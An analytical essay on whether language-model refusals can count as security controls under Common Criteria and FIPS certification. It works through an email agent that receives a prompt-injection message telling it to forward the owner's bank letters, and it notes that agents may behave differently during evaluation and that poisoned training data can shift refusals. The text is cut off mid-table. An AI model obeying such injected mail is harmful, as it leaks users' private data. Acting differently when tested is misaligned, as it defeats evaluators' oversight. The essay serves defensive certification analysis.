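# Security certification and probabilistic controls in language model agents

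## What a security certificate claims and what a model refusal is

In security certification, an accredited laboratory independent of the maker examines an IT product against written security requirements, and a public body reviews the laboratory's work. Buyers who can't examine the product themselves can then rely on the certificate. The main international framework is the Common Criteria, which governments use when they buy firewalls, routers, operating systems and many other products. FIPS 140-3 is an American standard for the components that perform encryption. Both suit security functions that are written as rules, such as a minimum key length or a lockout after several wrong passwords.

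Software built on large language models often relies on a control that is trained into the model rather than written as a rule. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests and to ignore hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. This training works much of the time, but only testing can show how often. Whether such a control could count toward certification depends first on what a certificate is.

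### One evaluation from start to finish

A manufacturer that wants to sell a router to a government first writes a *security target*, a document stating what the manufacturer claims the router does. It identifies the part that the evaluators will examine, called the *target of evaluation* (TOE). Everything else is the operational environment, which the evaluators take as given. The security target also lists *functional requirements*, which state what the router's security functions must do, and *assurance requirements*, which state what evidence the manufacturer must produce and what the evaluators must do with it. Many manufacturers take both lists from a *protection profile*, a reusable set of security requirements for one category of product.

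According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page, the maker then hires a laboratory, and a national certification body supervises the technical work and publishes the result. Patel (2026) describes the laboratory's side from experience as an evaluator in *SoK*, a catalogue of the ways evaluations go wrong. The evaluator unpacks the router and follows the maker's own guide to reach the *evaluated configuration*, the exact settings that the certificate will cover. The evaluator then runs the prescribed tests. Suppose the security target lists twelve cipher suites, which are named sets of algorithms that two machines can agree to use for an encrypted connection. The evaluator offers them to the router one at a time and finds that it accepts nine. Testing of that requirement stops, the maker amends the security target, and the review of that document reopens. The evaluator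 also searches public sources for known weaknesses that might apply to the router and tries the attacks they suggest.

Much of this work consists of provoking refusals. A security function mostly specifies what must not happen, so the evaluator attempts it, for example by entering a wrong password, sending an oversized packet, or presenting a deliberately broken chain of the digital credentials that machines use to identify each other. Patel points out that the router does not pass if it rejects the broken chain because of an unrelated error. A correct rejection is also harder to prove than a success, because a completed connection is evidence that it succeeded, while a rejection on an encrypted channel appears in the log as a closed connection with no visible cause.

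The laboratory writes this up in an evaluation technical report for the national scheme's reviewers. If they accept it, the scheme issues the certificate. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* page, every certificate must be accompanied by two public documents, the security target and a certification report that summarises the evaluation and explains how to use the product securely. The technical report is not published. By Patel's account, the process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

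### What the certificate covers

A security certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, using the standard method, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. Patel adds that every word of that claim matters, and what the claim leaves out supports this.

A security certificate does not claim that a product is free of vulnerabilities. Researchers defeated one certified PIN-entry device, used for card payments in shops, by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. Nobody in the evaluation had thought of such a simple attack. The certificate also covers only the features inside a boundary that the maker chooses. For example, the maker can declare in the security target that a company directory handles logins, and the laboratory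 then assumes that logins work instead of testing them. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but with enough of them the certificate no longer covers the parts of the product that customers use most.

A certificate applies only to the version of the product that was certified. According to the CCUF users' forum page *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a certificate for v1.0 no longer applies when the product moves to v1.0.1. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told users of a certified Cisco router to install a version that fixed a critical flaw, and noted that the fixed version had no certificate. The Centre also states that certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and tells buyers to consider the vendor's reputation and country of origin as well.

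### The two regimes and who requires them

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets out the evaluator's method step by step. Governments used to write the text and give it to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, to publish. For the 2022 version, the text passed from ISO to the governments instead, according to the foreword to the Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The standard has five parts: a general model, a catalogue of functional requirements, a catalogue of assurance requirements, a framework for writing evaluation methods, and a set of ready-made packages. The packages include the seven *evaluation assurance levels*, EAL1 to EAL7, which require progressively more evidence.

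The catalogue of ISO (2026) dates the new edition of part 5, which holds the packages, to April 2026, and the new editions of part 1 and the methodology to May. The changes that ISO lists for part 1 are revised terminology, better alignment with the methodology, and corrections of mistakes, and none of them concerns learned components. On Combitech's *Current Certifications*, a list from a Swedish evaluation company, certificates numbered 2026 still cite the 2022 version.

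Under the Common Criteria arrangement, governments accept each other's certificates. The arrangement reached 36 participants in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) reports that 18 countries issue certificates and 18 only accept them. The strongest demand comes from procurement rules. In the United States, products for national security systems need certification against protection profiles from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the body that runs the American scheme. That scheme has replaced the assurance levels with *exact conformance*, under which every product in a category meets the same protection profile, no more and no less. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, when its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that evaluating individual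 products was losing relevance, but it still recognises certificates from other countries.

FIPS 140-3 is narrower in scope. It sets requirements for a *cryptographic module*, the hardware or software that performs encryption and protects the keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2019 and runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they rely on cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information. The two regimes overlap in many products, because NIAP also requires a NIST certificate for every encryption algorithm that a security target claims, wherever NIST has a programme for testing it. Patel calls the cryptographic requirements the most exact in any protection profile. A device either computes the named algorithm or it does not, and the evaluation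 cannot proceed if the certificate was earned on a different processor or before the latest patch.

### An email agent and its three controls

A language model by itself only produces text. An *agent* connects the model to tools, outside data, memory and planning software, so that the model's text can trigger actions. This is roughly the description in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

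Suppose an agent looks after one person's email. It can search the mailbox and open and send messages. Every morning the owner asks for a summary of new mail and drafts of the routine replies. One day a stranger sends a message with a paragraph instructing the agent to find the latest letters from the owner's bank and forward them to an outside address. The agent has to open the message to summarise it, which puts the paragraph in the same stream of text as the owner's request. This is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user or operator. The agent should summarise the message and forward nothing. The agencies describe a similar attack, in which a phishing email gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

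The developer can use three different controls to guard against this. The first is training, in which the developer shows the model many examples of hidden instructions and rewards it for ignoring them, until it usually declines to follow them. The second is a classifier, a separate model that scans incoming mail for anything resembling an instruction, or scans the agent's proposed actions, and blocks what looks suspicious. The third is ordinary code, such as a permission check in the sending tool that rejects any address outside the owner's contact list, regardless of the model's output.

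The word *refusal* covers the first two of these because in both, a learned system declines. The permission check is a familiar kind of control. An evaluator can read it, test it with addresses on and off the list, and treat it much like the router's cipher suites.

A refusal can deserve credit even when a permission check is available, because the check has to allow some kinds of requests that are only sometimes legitimate. The agencies advise against relying on any single mechanism and say that controls on an agent's input only partly reduce the common risks. In one example from their guidance, an agent with broad write access is asked to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Tighter permissions would have saved the logs. But the email owner sometimes does want to forward a bank letter to a new accountant, and code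 that looks only at the address cannot tell that request from the stranger's. If the permission check allows forwarding to new addresses, the model has to refuse the stranger's request.

### Two senses of "probabilistic"

A refusal is a *probabilistic control*, one whose success on a given attempt can be stated only as a probability. The probability can come from two sources, which require different evidence.

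The obvious source is sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it draws one at random. The stranger's message might therefore meet a refusal on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. The Australian Signals Directorate names this randomness, together with shifts in the surrounding context, among the reasons why identical-looking prompts lead to different actions. Write p(x) for the probability that the agent obeys an injected message x. An attacker who sends the same message n times, with independent attempts, succeeds at least once with probability

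1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ.

If p(x) is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is about 10% for a hundred copies and 63% for a thousand. That is bad but manageable, because a laboratory can measure p(x) by repetition and an operator can limit the number of attempts. The operator can also remove most of the randomness by having the software always choose the most likely word.

Doing so does not make the refusal reliable. With sampling off, each possible message either always fails or always works (leaving aside small numerical variation in the hardware). The messages that work form a fixed set, and nobody knows what is in it. The only randomness left is in how a tester picks messages. If the tester draws them from some distribution D, the *refusal failure rate* is the average

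R(D) = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D,

and with sampling off this is simply the chance that a message drawn from D lands in the bad set. Change D and the rate changes, although the model is the same.

An attacker has no reason to draw messages from D. Suppose a laboratory tries 100,000 different injected messages and one gets through, for a measured failure rate of one in 100,000. An attacker who finds that message has a success rate near 100% and can send it to every mailbox where the same version of the agent runs under similar conditions. Limiting the number of attempts does not stop an attacker who needs only one. R(D) describes the average result when messages arrive by chance. It does not measure how hard the bad set is to find, which is what matters against an attacker who searches for it.

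Ordinary software also fails on a fixed, unknown set of inputs. For the PIN-entry device, one of those inputs involved a paperclip. No Common Criteria certificate has ever guaranteed the absence of such inputs, so occasional failures alone do not make refusals uncertifiable.

Passing a test supports a broader conclusion about an encryption algorithm than about a model. An encryption algorithm has vastly more possible inputs than any laboratory could try, yet a modest number of correct outputs is persuasive, because a published specification fixes the right answer for every input and a wrong implementation usually fails quickly. A model that has declined 10,000 injected messages offers no comparable reason to expect that it will decline the next one, if someone has worded that one carefully. Patel describes the same difficulty for evaluators. Tests under a protection profile cover a list,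 one entry at a time. A learned component has no such list, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. According to Patel, what a functional requirement for a classifier should assert is an open problem.

The assertion for the email agent is easy to write: when a received message contains an instruction to forward private mail, the agent does not forward it. Any single test is also easy to judge, since the bank letters either left the mailbox or stayed. Generalizing from many such results to messages nobody has tried is harder, especially since, as the agencies warn, agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

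ISO describes its standard as intentionally flexible, and warns in the same passage that unsuitable methods or inappropriate products can yield "meaningless evaluation results". So showing that a refusal can be written into the certification documents is not enough. Suppose the maker of the email agent draws the boundary around the model and lists the refusal in the security target as a functional requirement, with no permission check behind it. Can an evaluator reach a meaningful verdict on that requirement, and if so, at what assurance level and against how capable an attacker?

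## What each Common Criteria assurance level asks of a product

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) determines how closely a laboratory examines a product. The security target defines what the product has to do, so two firewalls with EAL4 certificates can offer quite different protection. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, point out that the level does not measure security, and that a higher level does not necessarily make a product safer for a particular use. For the email agent, the level determines what evidence the maker must provide to support the claim that the agent refuses injected instructions.

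### How the levels are built

The standard sorts assurance requirements into classes. Five cover the product and its development: design documents (ADV), guidance (AGD), life cycle (ALC), tests (ATE) and vulnerability analysis (AVA). Another class, ASE, covers the security target. Each class contains families, and each family contains numbered components, with higher numbers marking stricter requirements. In the design family ADV_TDS, for example, component 1 requires a description of the product's main parts, while component 6 requires a design written partly in mathematical notation.

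A level is a fixed selection of components, with at most one from each family. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) puts 13 components into EAL1 and 26 into EAL7. Each level adds to the one below it:

| Level | Design documents (ADV) | Life cycle (ALC) | Tests (ATE) | Vulnerability analysis: AVA_VAN level and attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of interfaces | Unique version label | Laboratory runs its own tests | 1, Basic |
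| EAL2, structurally tested | Security architecture; division into subsystems | Version-control system; secure delivery | Maker's tests, of which the laboratory repeats a sample | 2, Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Fuller description of subsystems | Security of the development site | Every interface and subsystem | 2, Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Division into modules; source code | Automated version control; well-defined development tools | As EAL3 | 3, Enhanced-Basic |
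| EAL5, semiformally designed and tested | **Semiformal** interface and design descriptions; well-structured internals | Coding standards; version control of development tools | Every module | 4, Moderate |
| EAL6, semiformally verified design and tested | **Formal** model of selected security policies; all code mapped to the design | Proof that site security is sufficient | Exhaustive tests of interfaces | 5, High |
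| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | **Formal** interface specification and high-level design | Measurable life-cycle model | Tests down to the code, all confirmed by the laboratory | 5, High |

A semiformal description uses a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as a state diagram, while a formal one uses mathematics, which makes proofs possible. The guidance requirements are the same at every level. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level a maker is likely to find affordable for an existing product line, and limits EAL7 in practice to products with a narrow security function.

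A maker can add components to a level or replace a component with a stricter one, which the standard calls *augmentation*. The standard does not recognise a level with a component removed, such as "EAL4 minus the design description", so a product cannot reach a level if nobody can write one of the documents that level requires.

ISO/IEC published the fifth edition of the part that defines the components, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026. The table follows the 2022 edition, which current certificates still cite.

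### A functional requirement for the email agent

For the refusal to count at any level, the security target must state it as a functional requirement. A draft for the email agent might read:

> The agent shall not send mailbox content to an outside address when the only instruction to do so comes from a received message.

The catalogue of functional requirements has no entry for this, but a Common Criteria list of corrections confirms that makers and profile authors may write their own *extended requirements*. The evaluator then applies a series of checks from the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

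One check is whether existing entries could already express the requirement clearly, and the draft should pass it. The closest entry is probably access control, in which rules decide who may do what to which data. Such rules can't distinguish the stranger's request from the owner's, because the agent acts with the owner's permissions both times.

The evaluator must also find that the requirement is measurable, so that "conformance or nonconformance can be demonstrated". A single forwarded bank letter demonstrates nonconformance, but a strict evaluator might reject the requirement because no number of refusals demonstrates conformance. A requirement that a router reject invalid credentials has the same weakness, since nobody can present every invalid credential. The methodology states that no formal method exists for proving a requirement measurable, and it refers evaluators to the existing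 catalogue as a model. The draft also passes by that standard, provided its wording settles the ambiguous cases. For example, if the owner has told the agent to handle whatever the accountant asks for, a message from the accountant is arguably not the only instruction.

From EAL2 upward, the security target must also show that its objectives deal with each threat. The threat need only be "sufficiently diminished", so the maker can admit that refusals only reduce prompt injection. The draft requirement, however, is worded "shall not", so one successful injection in the laboratory contradicts it. A version with a permitted failure rate would fit the objective better, but the evaluator would then need a way to measure the rate.

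### What the maker can supply

Guidance is the easiest part. The maker writes down the model version, the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives the model), the sampling settings and the permitted tools, and the evaluator uses this guidance to set up the evaluated configuration.

Keeping a product in that configuration is harder. Patel describes administrators who run a certified product for years without learning that a supplement describes its certified settings, and settings that are lost at the next reboot. An agent can leave its certified configuration in more ways. An operator who adds a sentence to the system prompt or connects a calendar has changed the tested configuration, with no visible sign of it. Patel recommends a status command that reports whether a device is still in its certified configuration. This would be fairly simple to build for an agent running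 on the operator's own machines, since software can compare checksums of the weights, prompt and settings with the certified values.

A model's maker can also meet the requirement for version control by giving the file of weights a version number, storing it with the training data and scripts, and restricting who may change them. From EAL3, the evaluation also covers the security of the development site, to give some confidence that nobody tampered with the product. For a model, that protection would have to extend to the training data, because someone who slips examples into it may change what the model refuses. EAL4 adds a requirement for well-defined development tools, which fits training poorly. A compiler's manual explains what a line of source code will do in the finished program, but there is no equivalent for what a training example will do in the finished model.

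Tests of refusals can meet the requirements for interface coverage through EAL5. EAL2 requires the maker to show which tests belong to which interfaces, and from EAL3 every interface needs a test. The email agent has only a few interfaces, and the maker could send many thousands of injected messages through the one that reads mail. At EAL6, the tests must be exhaustive and cover every parameter. Under the Common Criteria methodology, an activity is exhaustive only if its plan ensures that "all possible avenues have been exercised". One parameter of the email agent is the text of a message, and no plan covers all possible texts. Where testing is impractical, an evaluator may inspect the source code instead, but this does not help with a file of weights.

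Under the methodology, penetration tests should also be repeatable, so that a second evaluator can follow the same instructions and obtain an equivalent result. With random sampling switched on, an injection that works once in a thousand attempts may succeed in one laboratory and fail in another. The maker can switch sampling off in the evaluated configuration, or the evaluators can send each message many times. The methodology already allows an evaluator to replace physical testing with theoretical analysis when a first result can show that an attack will probably succeed after a given number of tries. For independent attempts, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ.

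Even at EAL1, the evaluator tests the product against published weaknesses, and many prompt injections for language models have been published. The product fails if one of them works and requires only Basic *attack potential*, a score for the effort an attack needs. If a working injection requires a higher attack potential, the evaluator records it as a residual vulnerability and the product can still pass.

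### Where the design evidence runs out

The maker can describe the agent's interfaces. At EAL1 the evaluator only checks that the descriptions seem plausible. By EAL3 the maker must explain each parameter meaningfully, and the Common Criteria methodology gives "parameter i which is an integer" as an example of an inadequate description. "The body of an incoming email" is better. The evaluator can't tell from it which emails lead to a refusal, but this level requires a description good enough to write tests from, which the maker can provide.

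The first difficulty comes at EAL2, with the security architecture family (ADV_ARC). The maker must explain how the security functions protect themselves from tampering, including corruption by input. An operating system might protect its security functions with privileged routines that ordinary programs cannot alter. In the email agent, the stranger's paragraph enters the same stream of text as the owner's request, and a successful injection is a case of corruption by input. The maker can describe countermeasures, such as markers around outside text and training that teaches the model to respect them, but this description does not show the evaluator whether the model does respect them.

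The same family requires an explanation of why nobody can bypass the security functions. A separate classifier suits this requirement because ordinary code can run it on every message. A trained refusal is harder to judge because, although every message passes through the model, the model has no distinct refusal step that the code could be sure to run.

An EAL2 evaluator could still accept such an architecture description. The methodology tells evaluators not to expect a complete analysis of self-protection at the lower levels, where only high-level design documents are available. It also cautions that "perfect" assurance is not the goal.

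The design family, ADV_TDS, leaves similar latitude at EAL2, where the maker can declare the model to be one subsystem and trace the requirement to it. The evaluator then has to understand what mechanism the subsystem uses and whether it is the right one. For example, if a security target promises access control lists and the design contains simpler permission bits, the design fails. For the refusal, the described mechanism would be that training has made the model likely to decline. In *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) compared the Common Criteria with an aviation standard and interviewed 18 experts who work with them. They found that checking whether the design is an "accurate and complete instantiation" of the requirements leaves much room for interpretation. A lenient evaluator could pass the refusal at EAL2. A pass at EAL3 is more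 doubtful, because the description must cover the main data structures and how the parts work together to enforce the requirement.

The argument becomes hard to sustain at EAL4. The design must describe individual modules in enough detail that someone could build a functionally equivalent one, and the maker must supply the source code or its equivalent. Read literally, these are requirements a language model could meet. Its layers carry out known matrix operations, and anyone with a description of them and the file of weights can rebuild the model. The weights and the software that runs them also meet the condition that the product can be generated "without further design decisions".

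This reading does not serve the purpose of the documents, which is to let the evaluator understand each security-enforcing module well enough to judge whether it implements the requirement soundly. But the same description of layers and matrix operations would fit a model with no refusal training. The two models would differ only in their weights, and nobody can point to the weights that implement the draft requirement as an evaluator can point to the code of a login module.

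Under the methodology, a maker who compiles a product from deliberately obfuscated source code must give the evaluator the readable original. Model weights are a loosely similar case, but they have no readable original. A maker could propose the training data and scripts instead, since these are what the developers actually edit. From them, the evaluator could learn what the developers wanted the model to refuse, but not how the model will respond to a new message.

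The maker therefore cannot supply the design evidence that EAL4 requires, and a strict evaluator could reject the refusal at EAL2. Only EAL1 requires no description of the internal design. This could change if interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, produced an account of refusals accurate enough to predict the response to new messages. The maker would still be unable to meet the higher levels. EAL6 requires a formal model of the security policy, and a policy about injected instructions would need a mathematical definition of what counts as an instruction in everyday language.

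### The missing list

American protection profiles pose another obstacle besides design documents, because they depend on what Patel calls enumerability. The maker must be able to write out a claim, such as the router's cipher suites, as a list for the evaluator to test, and a learned component has no such list.

Ordinary requirements can also cover endlessly many inputs, such as all the invalid credentials a router must reject. Evaluators can still test them because software usually treats inputs in groups. If a program divides all possible inputs into k groups and handles every member of a group the same way, then k tests, one for each group, settle its behaviour on all inputs. A credential that expired last Tuesday can stand in for one that expired last Wednesday, because the same line of code compares both dates with the clock. For a learned function, nobody knows the groups, and k might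 be nearly as large as the number of possible messages. An injection that fails in English may work in Welsh, or with a different signature at the bottom.

A profile author could still list known attack messages, but a maker could train the model against all of them and pass, even if a reworded version got through. The author could instead list techniques, such as white text on a white background, false claims of authority, or encoded instructions. That list would be short, but each entry would cover an unlimited number of messages, so one refusal would not show that the model resists the technique.

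Listing forbidden actions works better. The email agent has a handful of tools, so a profile's author can list every type of action that would count as a failure, such as sending a private letter to an outsider or deleting a message without being asked. The profile could therefore define failure exactly. Because nobody can list every possible input, evaluators would test a statistical sample of messages instead of the complete list they use for cipher suites.

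Interactions between requirements make the problem worse. Patel notes that profile tests check requirements one at a time and never prescribe combinations, such as resuming an old connection after its credential has been revoked. This leaves gaps between a router's functions even when evaluators have tested each one well. With a language model, almost every case is a combination, because the response to an injected paragraph may depend on what the owner asked for earlier, who appears to have sent the message and what else is in the mailbox.

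### Three routes to a certificate

The obstacles differ by certification route. Under EAL grading, the maker would naturally start at EAL1 and augment it with stricter version control and broader tests. Stronger attack testing is harder to add by itself because the standard's components depend on one another. The vulnerability analysis used at EAL4 requires the modular design description and the source code, which the maker lacks.

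The 2022 edition of the standard introduced *multi-assurance* evaluation, in which different parts of a product meet different assurance requirements. An agent's refusal might have to meet requirements similar to EAL1, while the permission check in its sending tool has to meet those of EAL4. Under the Common Criteria methodology, any module that serves both functions must satisfy both sets of requirements, and the evaluator must examine the rest of the product from the standpoint of each function, including whether the model could undermine the permission check. The maker also needs a combination of protection profiles that allows multi-assurance evaluation, and somebody would have to write one for agents.

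Profile authors and makers can also create extended assurance requirements, such as a prescribed statistical test of refusals. They must include instructions for the evaluator, and the requirement should not call for subjective judgement. Such a test could be added to an EAL, but it could not replace a missing design description.

The American scheme requires exact conformance to a profile, so the question of levels does not arise, and its vulnerability analysis generally considers only a Basic attacker, as at EAL1. The lack of a design description therefore matters much less, and the missing list becomes the main problem. The maker of the email agent also could not add the draft requirement to its security target unless the profile contained it. It would have to wait for a profile that covers refusals and prescribes how to test them.

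In the European Union, Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/482 created EUCC, a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. A product's vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) determines whether its certificate is "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN level 1 or 2, or "high", which corresponds to levels 3 to 5. The Cybersecurity Act associates "substantial" with attackers of limited skill and resources, and "high" with state-of-the-art attacks by attackers with significant skill and resources. AVA_VAN level 3 requires the modular design description and the source code, so a model's refusal could at most contribute to a "substantial" certificate, and only if the evaluator accepted the thinner design evidence or worked at AVA_VAN level 1.

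Patel describes a trade-off between the American and the graded approach. The American approach requires exact conformance, which makes products in one category comparable but gives up degrees of depth. The graded approach offers depth through its assurance levels, but the makers of two products at the same level may have made different claims about them. For a refusal, comparability may be more valuable than depth, at least for now. Buyers would learn something useful from seeing how three email agents fared on the same sample of injected messages, whereas the deeper levels require documents that none of the three makers could write.

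### Whether higher levels mean fewer vulnerabilities

Sun and colleagues hold that, of two products with the same necessary security features, the one with the higher assurance level is more secure, but the record gives reasons to doubt this.

The best-known case is ROCA, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2017 in chips used for smart cards and other security hardware. The chips generated prime numbers with a hidden structure, which let an outsider work out a private key from the public one. Each key still encrypted and decrypted correctly, so an ordinary functional test would not have revealed the flaw. Patel stresses that these chips were certified at high assurance levels, with claimed resistance to attackers of high potential. Researchers have since found other serious flaws in highly certified products, including TPM-Fail and Minerva, which exposed signing keys through small timing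 differences.

These cases show that a product certified at a high level can still have a severe vulnerability, but not how often this happens. For that, Patel points to the sec-certs study, in which Janovský and colleagues used software to analyse the public certification documents and match certified products with known vulnerabilities. They found that certain assurance requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is some evidence for stricter evaluation, but it is a correlation across very different products. Smart-card chips tend to be certified at high levels and network equipment at low ones. A chip is smaller, does less and is rarely exposed to the whole internet, so it might have fewer reported vulnerabilities however strictly the laboratory evaluated it.

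The laboratory's incentives also matter, because makers choose and pay it. Ferreira and colleagues report the criticism that some makers may prefer a laboratory that is cheaper, faster or less thorough. Patel adds that vulnerability analysis is especially sensitive to these incentives, because no instruction can tell an evaluator how to find an unknown flaw. The depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

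Design documents of the kind EAL4 requires did not prevent the flaw in the ROCA chips, but a readable mechanism also helps after a failure. Researchers traced ROCA to the way the chips generated primes, and a quick test can identify affected keys from their public half. A model's refusal has no such design documents. Someone who finds an injection that works on the email agent learns that one message gets through, but has no comparable test for finding the others.

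## How the Common Criteria rate mechanisms that fail by chance

Under the draft requirement, the email agent shall never forward private mail on a stranger's instruction. A password mechanism is likewise supposed to keep out everyone except the account's owner, but a stranger who guesses for long enough will get in. The Common Criteria have accommodated such mechanisms since the 1990s. The evaluator works out how much effort a break-in would take, and the product can pass if that effort is great enough.

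### The old strength-of-function claim

Version 2.1 of the standard, published on the Common Criteria Portal and dated August 1999, contained a family of assurance requirements called *strength of TOE security functions* (AVA_SOF). It covered functions that an attacker can defeat without bypassing, disabling or corrupting them. For example, a login routine that works as designed will still admit an attacker who guesses the password. The maker could support a claim about a function's strength with "a quantitative or statistical analysis" of the mechanism and of the effort needed to overcome it.

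The maker could claim a grade. SOF-basic meant adequate protection against attackers with low attack potential, SOF-medium against those with moderate potential, and SOF-high against those with high potential. The maker could also claim a specific metric, such as a maximum probability that a random guess succeeds, and then had to show that the mechanism met it. The evaluator had to confirm that the claims were correct.

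A refusal would have fitted the AVA_SOF family fairly well. The security target could have stated a refusal failure rate as the metric. The only design evidence AVA_SOF depended on was an informal description of the interfaces and a high-level design, and the email agent's maker could probably supply both. But AVA_SOF would have covered only the failure rate on typical messages. The attacker's best message, a carefully written injection, arguably corrupts the agent through its input, and version 2.1 dealt with corruption in a separate family for vulnerability analysis.

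The next major revision dropped the family. *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update*, a note of June 2005, announced that strength analysis would become part of vulnerability analysis because profiles and security targets would no longer make a separate strength claim. This reason mostly restates the change. The revision as a whole was meant to remove evaluation work that was redundant or added little assurance, and two separate analyses of the same password could well have looked redundant. The note does not object to statistical analysis itself. Version 3.0 was a draft for public comment, so in practice the family ended with version 3.1, and the second revision of that version's methodology appeared in September 2007.

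Evaluators therefore still analyse the strength of password mechanisms, but makers no longer publish a strength claim. A buyer can learn from the certificate what class of attacker the product resists, but the standard has no designated place to report the number used to reach that conclusion.

### How evaluators score an attack

In the current Common Criteria methodology, guessing is a *direct attack*, an attempt to overcome a "permutational or probabilistic mechanism". The strength of a permutational mechanism, such as a numeric passcode, depends on the number of possible combinations. The evaluator looks for such mechanisms in the design documents and the guidance, and independently confirms any assumption about them, such as how many login attempts the product allows per minute. If the strength depends on something a person chooses, such as the length of a password, the evaluator assumes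 the worst case. The analysis does not cover weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The evaluator then scores the attack on five factors and adds up the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 within a day, 1 within a week, 2 within a fortnight, 4 within a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for attacks of up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
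| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Restricted knowledge is what a maker shares under a non-disclosure agreement, while critical knowledge is known to only a few individuals. The window of opportunity depends on how much access the attack needs. Access is easy if the attack needs it for less than a day, moderate if less than a month, and difficult if a month or more. It is unlimited if the attacker runs no risk of detection.

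The total determines which levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) the product can still meet after the attack has succeeded:

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential required | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

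A laboratory can pass a product despite knowing of a successful attack, if the attack scores high enough for the claimed level. The weakness is then called a *residual vulnerability*, meaning that an attacker of the assumed strength cannot exploit it in the product's intended environment. Exploiting it must take at least Enhanced-Basic attack potential at AVA_VAN.1 and 2, at least Moderate at level 3, at least High at level 4, and more than High at level 5.

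According to the methodology, the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for the type of technology. Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table. The 2022 text presents the whole scheme in an informative annex, but ISO/IEC made that annex normative in the May 2026 edition. In its *Liaison Statement* (2026), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group responsible for the standard, says it is drafting an attack potential table for image recognition by deep learning, which other fields can choose to use. The table was still a working draft in March 2026, and the group announced no equivalent for language models.

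### The pass-number example

The methodology includes a full worked example of a direct attack. In the example, users of a network choose their own pass numbers of four to six digits, which cannot repeat a digit or contain runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. Nobody effectively controls who uses the terminals or for how long.

The worst case is a user who chooses only four digits. With no repeated digit, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible codes. Excluding the seven rising runs and seven falling runs leaves 5,026. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failed attempt, but the count of failures resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five attempts every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock. On average, the attacker has to try half the codes, which takes 2,513 attempts, or about 42 hours.

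The methodology describes an attacker who is a layman with standard equipment, no inside knowledge and easy access to the terminals, and who succeeds within days. It gives this attack a total of 1 and rates it below Basic, but neither result quite fits the tables. An attack that takes between a day and a week scores 1 for time, and easy access scores another 1, so the total should be 2. Strictly, 42 hours at a terminal is more than "easy" access allows, and rating it "moderate" would raise the total to 5. The total is 1 only if the unguarded terminals count as unlimited access. In the current table, Basic starts at 0, so no attack can fall below it. The verdict is the same either way, because a product fails at every level if an attack scoring fewer than 10 points succeeds.

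If every user chose a longer code of six digits, there would be 151,190 codes, and the average attack would take about 52 days. That scores 7 points for time, so the product would still fail if time were the only factor scored.

In the example, an average time to success calculated from stated assumptions counts as evidence of resistance. This average does not account for luck, although an attacker has a 29% chance of finding a four-digit code within the first 24 hours. The example is a useful precedent for refusals, because the rate at which they fail also implies an attacker's average time to success.

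### The email agent on the same scale

The methodology contains no calculation for a refusal. The figures below come from applying its tables to the email agent, and are an illustration rather than an official rating.

Suppose an attacker sends the agent r injected messages an hour, and each has the same independent probability p of success. The attacker then needs 1/p messages on average. For the average attack to last longer than T hours,

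p < 1 / (r × T).

As in the pass-number example, let r be 60. The attacker is a layman with standard equipment, public knowledge and unlimited access, so only elapsed time scores points. Meeting AVA_VAN.1 or 2 takes 10 points, which means an average time of more than two months. Two months are about 1,460 hours, or 87,600 messages, so the refusal failure rate has to be below 1 in 87,600. The same method gives the other entries in this table:

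| Level | Points needed | One account, time alone | 100 accounts, time alone | One account, access "difficult" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
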